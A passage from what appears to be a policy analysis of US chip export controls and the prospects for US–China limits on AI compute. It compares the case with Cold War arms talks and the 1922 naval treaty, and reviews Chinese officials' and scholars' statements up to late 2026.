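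The Soviet government had been willing to make concessions for trade as long as the concessions stayed private and the reward was worthwhile. It stopped making them when Congress made the demand public and cut the reward. This is close to what Drezner's theory of sanctions predicts for adversaries, who worry about looking weak in later disputes. It also shows that Congress can undermine a bargain the executive branch has made.

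Arms talks continued despite the trade dispute. President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second SALT treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974. On 15 January 1975, just after the rejection, Dobrynin had lunch with Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States* (1975), the Americans endorsed a message from Brezhnev that the dispute should not discourage the two countries from making progress on everything else. Kissinger expected an arms agreement to be the main result of Brezhnev's next visit.

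Kissinger didn't want to be too clear in public about whether the dispute would damage détente. He told Dobrynin that some uncertainty would put pressure on Congress to change the law. This had apparently begun to work, as Jackson had sent an aide to suggest raising the credit limit to $1 billion. Public statements about linkage (making progress on one issue depend on concessions in another) can therefore be misleading. In this case, the American side had a reason to exaggerate the linkage.

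Dobrynin was writing for superiors who had just rejected the trade terms, so he had some reason to report that the rejection had done little harm. But the order of events supports his account. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) places the rejection before a further round of SALT diplomacy in 1975. The second treaty took until 1979, and the Senate never approved it. Disputes over cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber held up the negotiations, and it is hard to know whether the failed trade deal also slowed them. Congress kept the Jackson–Vanik amendment in force for Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. If Congress writes the chip controls into law, a president may find them similarly hard to trade away.

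### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

The clearest case of a leader citing the embargo against an arms proposal is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reply to President Reagan at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Reagan wanted to build a missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and offered to share its benefits with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. The US *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for 11 October records him saying that the United States wouldn't supply oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing high technology would take "a second American Revolution".

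This supports part of the foreclosure claim, because the embargo gave Gorbachev good reason to doubt a promise of future sharing. Chinese leaders could have the same doubt about proposals for democracies to win the AI race first and share the benefits later. They could argue that if the United States won't sell China its best chips now, it would be unlikely to share something far more powerful.

But the summit failed over whether the United States could test SDI outside laboratories during the next ten years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the last session shows that Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their strategic nuclear weapons in that period. Gorbachev said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban testing in space.

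Gorbachev had also insisted that the Soviet proposals were a package. Reagan replied that there should be no such linkage, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that morning. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the linkage for intermediate-range missiles, and in December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. This suggests that a government can give up a linkage it has called essential.

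That same year, Americans learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had seriously breached the embargo by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The US Senate voted in June to punish the companies, but the breach didn't stop the missile talks, and the same Senate approved the INF Treaty the following May. However, unlike missile inspectors, who had no reason to look for milling machines, inspectors counting AI chips might well find smuggled ones.

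### Why Japan accepted less, and why it left

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, as a compute cap might also have to, although the treaty did not involve an embargo. The United States proposed a 5:5:3 ratio of battleships and other capital ships for itself, Britain and Japan. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000.

Japanese strategists doubted that a fleet 60% as large as the American one could win a war in the Pacific. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the interwar naval treaties, Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific. Without well-equipped forward bases, an American fleet would be weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters. The United States and Britain agreed to a modified version of the freeze and also let Japan keep its new battleship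 *Mutsu*. Japan could accept a smaller fleet because it also got limits on Pacific bases, which mattered to its security.

Japan also knew that it was likely to lose a race. President Harding planned to talk sweetly at first and then, if the others refused, to tell them "it's a race". American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables and could confirm what Japan would accept. The United States therefore had both the leverage and the private information that negotiators usually lack in Fearon's model.

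The treaty worked fairly well for several years, although the competition partly moved to cruisers, whose total tonnage it did not limit. A limit on training runs would similarly leave out the computation used to run models. In 1930 the three countries agreed in London to limit cruisers and other smaller ships. Japan got nearly 70% of the American total, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that refusing could start an arms race Japan would lose. The naval chief of staff, Kanji Kato, wanted a clear 70%, and the navy claimed that signing the London treaty had violated the emperor's right of supreme command, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Later that year a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Kato's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

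In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. A note from its ambassador, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to "the ratio system". A newspaper report from that month, *Full Security*, quotes a Japanese complaint about "our inferior ratio" and a demand for a common upper limit for every navy. The US secretary of state replied in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) that countries should have equal security, but not equal armaments if their defensive needs differ.

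An American negotiator could use Hull's argument to defend a cap that gave the United States twice as much compute as China. Japan accepted a similar argument in 1922. But the Naval Institute points out that years of bargaining over ratios made fleet size a measure of status, and that limits on bases could not make up for the lower status of a smaller fleet. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations before it abandoned the treaty, so it might have abandoned even a more generous one.

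The Japanese case shows that a proud rising power may accept a lower ceiling than its rivals have if it gets something valuable in return. Japan stayed in the treaty for nearly 15 years. But the ratio gave opponents at home a grievance to use against every government that defended it. Gorbachev similarly warned at Reykjavik that if an agreement had a loser, the loser would try to undermine it after ratification.

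### China's suspensions of dialogue

China has been readier than the Soviet Union was in 1975 to suspend talks on one subject over a dispute about another. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including climate change.

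China resumed these contacts while the chip controls were in force. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks in November 2022, about five weeks after the United States announced the controls. Washington tightened them in October 2023. On 6 November, China held official talks on nuclear arms control with the United States, and later that month the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts. This suggests that Beijing was not determined to answer the chip controls by refusing to talk. But talking commits a government to very little, so these contacts don't show that China would have signed an agreement.

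China stopped the nuclear talks in July 2024. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed US arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). Since the November meeting, the United States had approved several arms packages, including $360 million of drones and loitering munitions. Lin said that talks could resume if the United States respected China's "core interests" and created the right conditions. The US State Department replied that linking the two issues increased the risk of an arms race.

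Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, doubts that Taiwan was the only reason China suspended the talks. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (2024) also lists tariffs, US military activity near China, and restrictions on China's access to critical technologies among the grievances. Kulacki notes that Lin referred to other American behaviour without specifying it. The chip controls could therefore have contributed, but the longer list of grievances is Kulacki's interpretation, and Lin named only the arms sales.

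The talks also weren't giving either side much. American officials had wanted China to be more open about its growing arsenal, and one complained that they had learned nothing new. According to Kulacki, the Chinese side saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". Beijing could therefore protest by suspending the talks without losing much. The Soviet Union had more to lose in 1975, because a SALT treaty would have limited American weapons. Similarly, China may be less likely to sacrifice compute talks that offer a real limit on American data centres than talks that mainly ask it to disclose more.

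Some cooperation on nuclear risks continued after the 2024 suspension. Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months later. By October 2026 the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington still required respect for China's key interests before any arms control consultations, as Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆* (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) shows that diplomacy continued in December, so the November chip rule had apparently not stopped it.

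Taiwan has been the more consistent threat to dialogue. In February 2026, Beijing privately warned that a $20 billion arms sale to the island could derail a planned visit by President Trump, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Negotiations on compute would face the same danger even if Washington removed every chip control. The phrase "core interests" is also flexible enough that Beijing could extend it to chips.

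### How compute differs from missiles

The main weakness of the Cold War comparison is that CoCom didn't restrict what the treaties limited. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so it could use its full SALT allowance without buying anything from the West, and Washington could offer trade and credits without directly adding to the Soviet arsenal. Neither would be true of a deal on compute, because it would limit the same chips that the export controls restrict. This makes the controls harder to keep separate from the negotiations than CoCom was, but also more valuable as a concession.

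The Soviet Union also had less trade to lose. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Moscow had chosen not to trade openly with the West, which made the embargo easier to enforce. Chinese technology companies, by contrast, were major customers of American chipmakers when the controls began, so the restrictions took away something they already had. That may cause more resentment.

Verification was easier in 1972 as well. Under SALT I and the ABM Treaty, each country checked the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites can photograph missile silos and find large data centres, but they can't count the chips inside a data centre or see what the chips are doing. The INF Treaty is a better precedent, because it allowed inspectors into both countries, including permanent teams outside a missile factory in each, while the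 embargo was still in force. Gorbachev had predicted at Reykjavik that the Soviet side would want verification "three times more" than the Americans. But the INF inspectors were checking for banned missiles and didn't need access to commercially valuable computers.

The Soviet Union signed SALT I when its arsenal was close to parity with the American one. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union refused an American proposal to put them under international control. China now cites its smaller arsenal as a reason not to join three-way nuclear talks. Its ambassador Shen Jian said in February 2026 that China's arsenal was "not in the same league" as the largest ones, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. If Beijing thinks about compute the same way, a larger American lead would make it want to catch up before negotiating,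 which is the opposite of what McGuire expects. Japan in 1922 is the best historical example on McGuire's side, but its leaders believed they couldn't win a race, and they received a concession that made second place tolerable.

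## What the Chinese government has said

Chinese officials have criticised the US chip controls many times since October 2022 and have published several proposals for governing AI. In the statements discussed here, they do not propose a limit on compute, nor do they make relaxing the chip controls a condition for discussing AI safety or accepting such a limit. By contrast, when China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024, a Foreign Ministry spokesman named what the United States would have to do before they could resume.

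### Complaints about the chip controls

Within a day of the first chip rule, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" and preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", The Independent reported.

The Commerce Ministry followed two days later. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) quoted an official who told Washington to abandon its practices immediately. The official also welcomed Washington's recent removal of nine Chinese entities from its "unverified list", and credited joint efforts by the two countries, although Washington had added 31 others. The list covers foreign companies whose use of American goods US officials have been unable to check. Companies usually leave it after a successful check, so the ministry was probably praising the result of American inspections in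 China. This is only a small precedent for verification, since a visit to one importer reveals far less than a visit to a large data centre.

Over the next four years, the two ministries repeated a few standard charges. The most common was that the United States had "overstretched" the concept of national security, meaning it treated ordinary trade as a security matter. Mao made this charge in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022). She made it again on 12 November 2026, when a reporter asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought Nvidia H200 chips despite the controls. She said China's position on US chips was "consistent", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

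In January 2025, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction," meaning that it imposes its rules on companies in other countries. The ministry was objecting to the diffusion rule, which restricted the chips much of the world could buy (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*, 2025). It made its strongest charge later that year, when it opened an investigation into US chip measures and called them "containment and suppression" of China's progress in advanced chips and AI (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation*).

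If Chinese leaders believe this, it supports the foreclosure claim. But the ministries use much the same wording about restrictions that have little to do with AI. In September 2025, Washington blacklisted Chinese entities in biotechnology, aerospace and logistics as well as semiconductors. The Commerce Ministry again accused the US of overstretching national security and abusing export controls, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*. It also accused the US of long-arm jurisdiction in its remarks on another set of listings a month later. The charges are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing views compute in particular.

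### What China has threatened

The Chinese government's threats have changed more than its accusations. In October 2022, the Commerce Ministry official made no threats. When the United States tightened the rule a year later, the ministry told it to remove the chip controls and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). The ministry used the same phrase about the diffusion rule.

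The ministry was more specific in May 2025, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance that treated using some Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, anywhere in the world as a likely breach of US rules. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) reported the ministry's warning that anyone who helped enforce the guidance could be liable under Chinese law, including the anti-foreign sanctions law. A company with business in both countries might then be unable to obey both governments. The ministry also argued that the guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025).

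By contrast, the ministry responded mildly in June 2026 when reporters asked about an American move to close "loopholes" in the chip rules. *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reports that its spokeswoman, He Yongqian, urged the United States to correct its practices as soon as possible but made no threats. About two weeks earlier, the two governments had announced plans for an AI dialogue, which she didn't mention. She may have been protecting the improved relationship, or the loophole may have seemed minor.

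China carries out some of its threats. In June 2026 it put 10 US entities on an export restriction list and took measures against 46 companies in government procurement. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference* (2026) attributes these steps to Washington's expansion of its list of "Chinese military companies". In August China took countermeasures against the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, according to the ministry's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Countermeasures Against the U.S. Federal Communications Commission*. In the June case at least, Beijing retaliated with its own business restrictions but kept talking about AI.

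### China's proposals for governing AI

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). China's Commerce Ministry condemned the tightened US chip rule the same day. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the United States had issued the rule only the day before and drafting an initiative takes longer than a day.

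The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States and its chip controls are the obvious target, although the text names neither.

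The Chinese text is harsher than the English. It describes both the obstruction of other countries' AI and the cutting of the supply chain as malicious (恶意), a word the English version leaves out both times. It also has "development barriers" (发展壁垒) where the English has only "barriers". The English version therefore reads mainly as a complaint about the effects of American policy rather than about American motives, as in the Chinese.

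On safety, China proposes that developers keep AI under human control and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also wants a system for testing AI by level of risk. China could do all of this with its own regulators checking its own companies, so it isn't the kind of verification a compute agreement would need. China supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution for AI, but doesn't suggest that the institution inspect anything.

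A training-run limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would apply equally to everyone, which is consistent with the Initiative's call for equal rights and "equal rules". A cap that allowed America twice as much compute as China would be much harder to defend in these terms, which supports the view that Beijing would insist on an equal ceiling. Still, governments often sign agreements that fall short of their stated principles, as Japan did in 1922.

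In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published China's next major proposal, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The plan calls for more compute, through faster construction of data centres and "intelligent computing power". It also calls for helping developing countries gain access to AI and for action to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It includes efficiency standards for energy and water, but no limit on how much computing power a country may have.

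Parts of the plan might still help people negotiating a limit. It proposes common standards for computing power, which could help inspectors count Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same units. It also proposes that countries share information about AI safety risks and mutually recognize safety assessments. However, the plan lists mutual recognition among measures to help developing countries build AI capacity. Mutual recognition would also mean accepting another country's test results, whereas verification is meant for governments that don't want to rely on each other's claims.

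China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others. Neither source lists the United States. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

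The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. According to RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. They don't include limiting or inspecting compute. Without the United States as a member, the organisation couldn't settle a US–China cap, though it could give Beijing more support for its position on equal access.

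Beijing prefers to handle global AI rules through the United Nations, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said when asked how the new organisation would relate to the UN (*MFA Regular Press Conference*, 2026). But it has also agreed to talk to Washington directly.

Chinese officials also talked about AI risks in more detail in 2026. Xi called for monitoring, early warning, emergency response and better measures to prevent a loss of control. Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, noted reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to want limits on training runs whether or not it needs American chips. The foreclosure and leverage claims both leave this out. But Sun, who coordinates AI policy at the Foreign Ministry, also warned against letting a few countries and companies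 monopolise AI resources, and a limit that froze the current distribution of chips would let them do so.

### The statements of November 2026

The US rule on remote access to chips came out on 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Xi and Trump were due to meet in Shenzhen. The Commerce Ministry said such US practices "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of ...", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

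In the Chinese wording quoted in Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), the Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" (必要措施), the usual vague formula, while the Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures" (反制措施) if the United States "insists on going its own way" (一意孤行). The Commerce Ministry also left room for a negotiated solution by asking Washington to return to resolving differences through consultation.

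Neither ministry said which understanding Washington had supposedly broken. It could have been a specific promise about chips or a general agreement to keep relations stable. If it was a specific promise, the rule would give China good reason to doubt American commitments on compute. The charge is much weaker if the agreement was only general, because almost any unfriendly act would break it.

Xi was conciliatory when he met Trump on 19 November. According to the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout doesn't mention chips. Xi asked for concrete action on the leaders' consensus and for the two sides to address each other's trade concerns, and either request may have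 been an indirect reference to the new rule. He was more direct about Taiwan, telling the United States to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

The earlier statement on AI dialogue was equally positive. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said that the two "leading AI powers" needed to cooperate on developing and governing the technology. He didn't mention the chip controls or set any terms.

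China therefore still publicly supported AI safety talks two days after its officials had condemned a new chip restriction. This is some evidence against the strong version of the foreclosure claim. But Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week and had little reason to start a public quarrel, and he gave up little by agreeing to talk.

### Complaints, threats and conditions

Xi came closest to linking safety and chips in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In the second of his four points about AI, which was about safety, he called for AI to remain under human control. He then said that countries should also oppose overstretching national security in the field of AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He connected the two requests with 同时, which usually just means "at the same time". The official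 English translation uses "in the meantime", which could suggest that China will wait for something, but Xi didn't say that either request depended on the other.

Beijing has been much more explicit about exchanges on other trade issues. In November 2025, China's transport ministry suspended special port fees on US ships for one year, alongside a US suspension of measures against Chinese shipping, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau. At the June 2026 press conference where she criticised the chip rules, He Yongqian also described plans for reciprocal tariff cuts on equal amounts of trade.

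| Subject | What Chinese officials said | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear talks, July 2024 | Talks can resume if the US respects China's core interests | Condition for talks |
| Port fees, November 2025 | China suspends its fees in step with a US suspension | Explicit exchange |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | The two presidents have agreed to hold talks | No condition |
| AI safety, July 2026 | Keep AI under human control and stop overstretching national security | Two requests, neither dependent on the other |
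| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | China will take countermeasures if the US persists | Conditional threat |

In its November threat, the ministry made retaliation conditional on American behaviour, but it didn't say that the retaliation would affect AI talks. China's 2023 demand that Washington remove its controls wasn't a condition, because China offered nothing in return. Beijing hasn't publicly proposed any limits on compute, so it has had no proposal to attach a condition to.

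### Why the private terms may be different

China has good reasons not to say publicly what it would concede in return for relief from export controls. The Commerce Ministry has said that American abuse of export controls violates international law. If China then offered to accept safety limits in return for relief, it would be making a concession to get the United States to stop doing something that China says it has no right to do. The offer would also reveal how much China needed the chips and, if Drezner is right, weaken China's position in later disputes.

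Chinese officials raise demands privately, as they did over arms for Taiwan in February 2026 and, according to McGuire, over the chip controls at the 2024 AI talks. A public readout wouldn't necessarily show whether they had only raised a complaint or had refused to continue until the other side fixed it, because each government chooses what to include in its own account.

China's private terms could also be softer than its public ones. Soviet leaders made concessions on emigration only while they could do so quietly. China might likewise accept a modest limit or some inspections in return for chips if both governments could present the two decisions as unrelated. It might also have no interest in such a trade, and its public statements would look much the same in either case.

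## What Chinese scholars and policy advisers argue

Scholars can discuss compromises that a ministry couldn't mention without seeming to offer them, so their writing may hint at terms Beijing hasn't stated. Chinese foreign-policy scholars mostly want AI safety talks with the United States, and several say that American technology restrictions make those talks harder. They say very little about limiting compute. Other Chinese experts have objected strongly to the related idea that leading AI companies should slow down.

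### How close the writers are to the government

Much of this writing comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In June 2026 it published Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of five essays. According to the collection, China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance commission research from CISS, so officials probably know CISS's work. But the essays express their authors' views, and two of the five authors work at other universities.

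Two other institutions are closer to the state: the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large Beijing think tank that foreign analysts widely link to the Ministry of State Security, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a government body. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that both supported engagement on AI before the May summit. Zhao Hai of the Academy called in January for official talks to resume. The Institutes published an essay arguing that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective AI governance. The newsletter cautions that such views aren't official policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

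Chinese writers can discuss the dangers of AI fairly openly, but they can't describe the Communist Party as one of them. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how Chinese outlets handled an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The financial news provider Wall Street News translated nearly all of it, including the general argument about authoritarian misuse, but left out the paragraph that named the Party as a threat. Another translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

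This probably limits what scholars can write about verification. The case for inspecting Chinese data centres is that China might cheat, which a scholar in Beijing would find hard to discuss in print.

Milder criticism of the government is possible. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published in the American magazine Foreign Policy, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian argued that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the coming AI talks, and that the United States was shaping much of the discussion as a result. CISS posted a Chinese translation three days later that kept the criticism.

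### The Tsinghua essays

Xiao wrote her essay in the June collection before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. She argues that AI makes accidents between rivals more dangerous. As systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may not be able to tell whether a failure is a malfunction or an attack. If the two countries distrust each other, each is likely to assume it is an attack. They therefore need ways to communicate about AI incidents, most of all when relations are bad.

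She complains that Washington increasingly treats AI only as a contest. She warns that if both governments see every advance by the other as a loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult "precisely when it is most necessary". She mentions export controls once, as one of several policies that Washington justifies on national security grounds. She asks the United States for "a shift in mindset" but doesn't ask it to repeal any particular rule.

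Xiao makes a mild version of the foreclosure claim. She thinks containment leaves less room for cooperation, but she also reports that Chinese and American experts have kept talking seriously about AI risks while the controls have been in place.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that the two countries are unlikely to be open with each other about them soon. He adds that verification problems and a lack of trust make talks harder still. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as AI's effects on employment, its uses in disaster forecasting and methods for assessing its risks. On military AI, he would build on the 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons, for example by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

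Sun Chenghao doesn't say where a compute limit would fit into this sequence. By his reasoning it would probably come late, because inspectors would need access to data centres that may do military work and hold commercial secrets. They would need that access even if Washington lifted every chip control. His essay therefore gives some support to the view that the controls are a side issue, and that secrecy and mistrust would prevent a compute agreement anyway.

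Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, compares how the two countries are approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many subjects. He calls the American approach "model-centric", with a few large companies concentrating money and computing power on building more capable models. The government helps with infrastructure, research funding and export controls. He says China is following a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up places to use AI and coordinates government departments so that the technology spreads through the economy. China's strategic documents don't use the term artificial general intelligence.

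Lu sees risks in both approaches. The American one could stall if a favoured technique stops working, while the Chinese one takes a lot of effort to coordinate and may take an unpredictable amount of time to produce breakthroughs.

He doesn't discuss a bargain, but his comparison suggests that Beijing might accept a limit on the largest training runs more readily than a cap on total computing power. A country that mainly wants AI in factories and public services would lose fairly little from a training-run limit. It would lose more from a compute cap, since it would need many chips to run its models for hundreds of millions of users.

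The contrast between the two countries may not last. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees that China puts more weight on applications but thinks the two approaches are converging. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Guancha.cn, she said that China was strengthening its work on frontier models while the United States was catching up on power grids and industrial uses. If she is right, China will become less interested in a limit on training runs as its own runs grow.

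Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks neither country is likely to give up an advantage in military AI voluntarily. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security". His main practical proposal is a communication channel for use when something goes wrong with a military AI system. Officials would only tell each other when it happened, which sector it affected, whether someone might have faked the signs of it, and what they were doing to contain it, without trying to settle who was to blame.

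Qi Haotian uses "verify" in describing this exchange to mean confirming that an incident is real. Checking whether a country is keeping an agreement would require much more access. The most access he suggests is that the two countries might one day share some of their testing practices and safety information, within narrow limits.

In the fifth essay, Dong Ting of CISS applies similar thinking to disinformation. She proposes that the two governments take a few hours to consult before responding politically to a suspicious video, and compares this to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. She chose steps that don't require the two sides to set aside their disagreements, which presumably include the one over chips.

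None of the five essays mentions a compute cap or a training-run limit. They discuss computing power mainly as something that countries build and concentrate. Qi Haotian's earlier article, *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025), includes a case study on the governance of computing power, but that case study is about energy consumption. The article sorts AI relations between countries by how serious the risks are and how easy they are to identify. It also argues that when countries disagree about how serious a risk is, they differ in how willing they are to cooperate, which is relevant to any limit on compute.

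### Xiao's advice before the official talks

Xiao's Foreign Policy article appeared on 31 August 2026, after the two governments had agreed to talks but before they had held them. She was more critical of both sides than in her earlier essay. She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing wanted technical discussions but hadn't said what they should achieve. Distrust was also spreading to AI security. After a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

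She proposed starting with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, especially in cyberattacks and biology. The governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that AI should never be used to attack, and set up a joint technical group on testing models and reporting accidents. They could also name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She wanted scientists to take part in such exchanges without worrying about the political consequences or future travel.

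Xiao wrote that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". This modest request would leave all existing chip controls in place and allow new ones at other times. She treats the controls as an irritant but doesn't make their removal a condition for the talks.

In November, Washington did roughly what she had advised against by announcing the remote-access rule just before the Shenzhen summit. Xi's public support for AI safety talks at the summit doesn't prove her wrong, because she was writing about what the talks could achieve. A polite summit statement doesn't show whether Chinese officials became less willing to share technical information.

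### Fudan's reading of the May summit

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, connects chips and AI talks more directly. It calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogue. Outsiders can see whether a government approves and delivers chips more easily than they can tell whether it is serious about safety. By that measure, each new American restriction is evidence of bad faith.

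The commentary doesn't make lifting the controls a precondition, though. It expects the two governments to hold gradual, technical talks on specific chip issues but doesn't expect Washington to relax the controls completely. Three research assistants wrote it, so it is weaker evidence of what senior advisers think than Xiao's or Cai's work.

The commentary's most useful conclusion for a future bargain is that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on a supply it can't rely on. The United States had offered H200 chips on condition that the US government received part of the revenue and that the chips passed through the United States for testing. Chinese officials could see the revenue share as paying Washington for China's own computing infrastructure. The testing requirement raised fears that someone would tamper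 with the chips or install backdoors.

This creates a problem for the leverage claim. According to bargaining theory, Washington can safely trade chips for an agreement if it delivers them in instalments or rents out computing power that it can cut off. The Fudan researchers object to this kind of dependence, so Beijing may place little value on an offer that is safe for Washington. Beijing would value an unconditional supply, but Washington would then have no leverage over China once the chips arrived.

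### Has self-sufficiency made the controls irrelevant?

China would have less reason to bargain for American chips if it could make enough of its own. The Fudan commentary reports that Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. This is a large share for an industry under export controls, but foreign companies still supplied more than half.

Cai, the Fudan centre's deputy director, told Guancha.cn in August that the controls had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the global frontier. She cited Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that impressed American developers, although Moonshot acknowledged that the model was still behind the best US systems.

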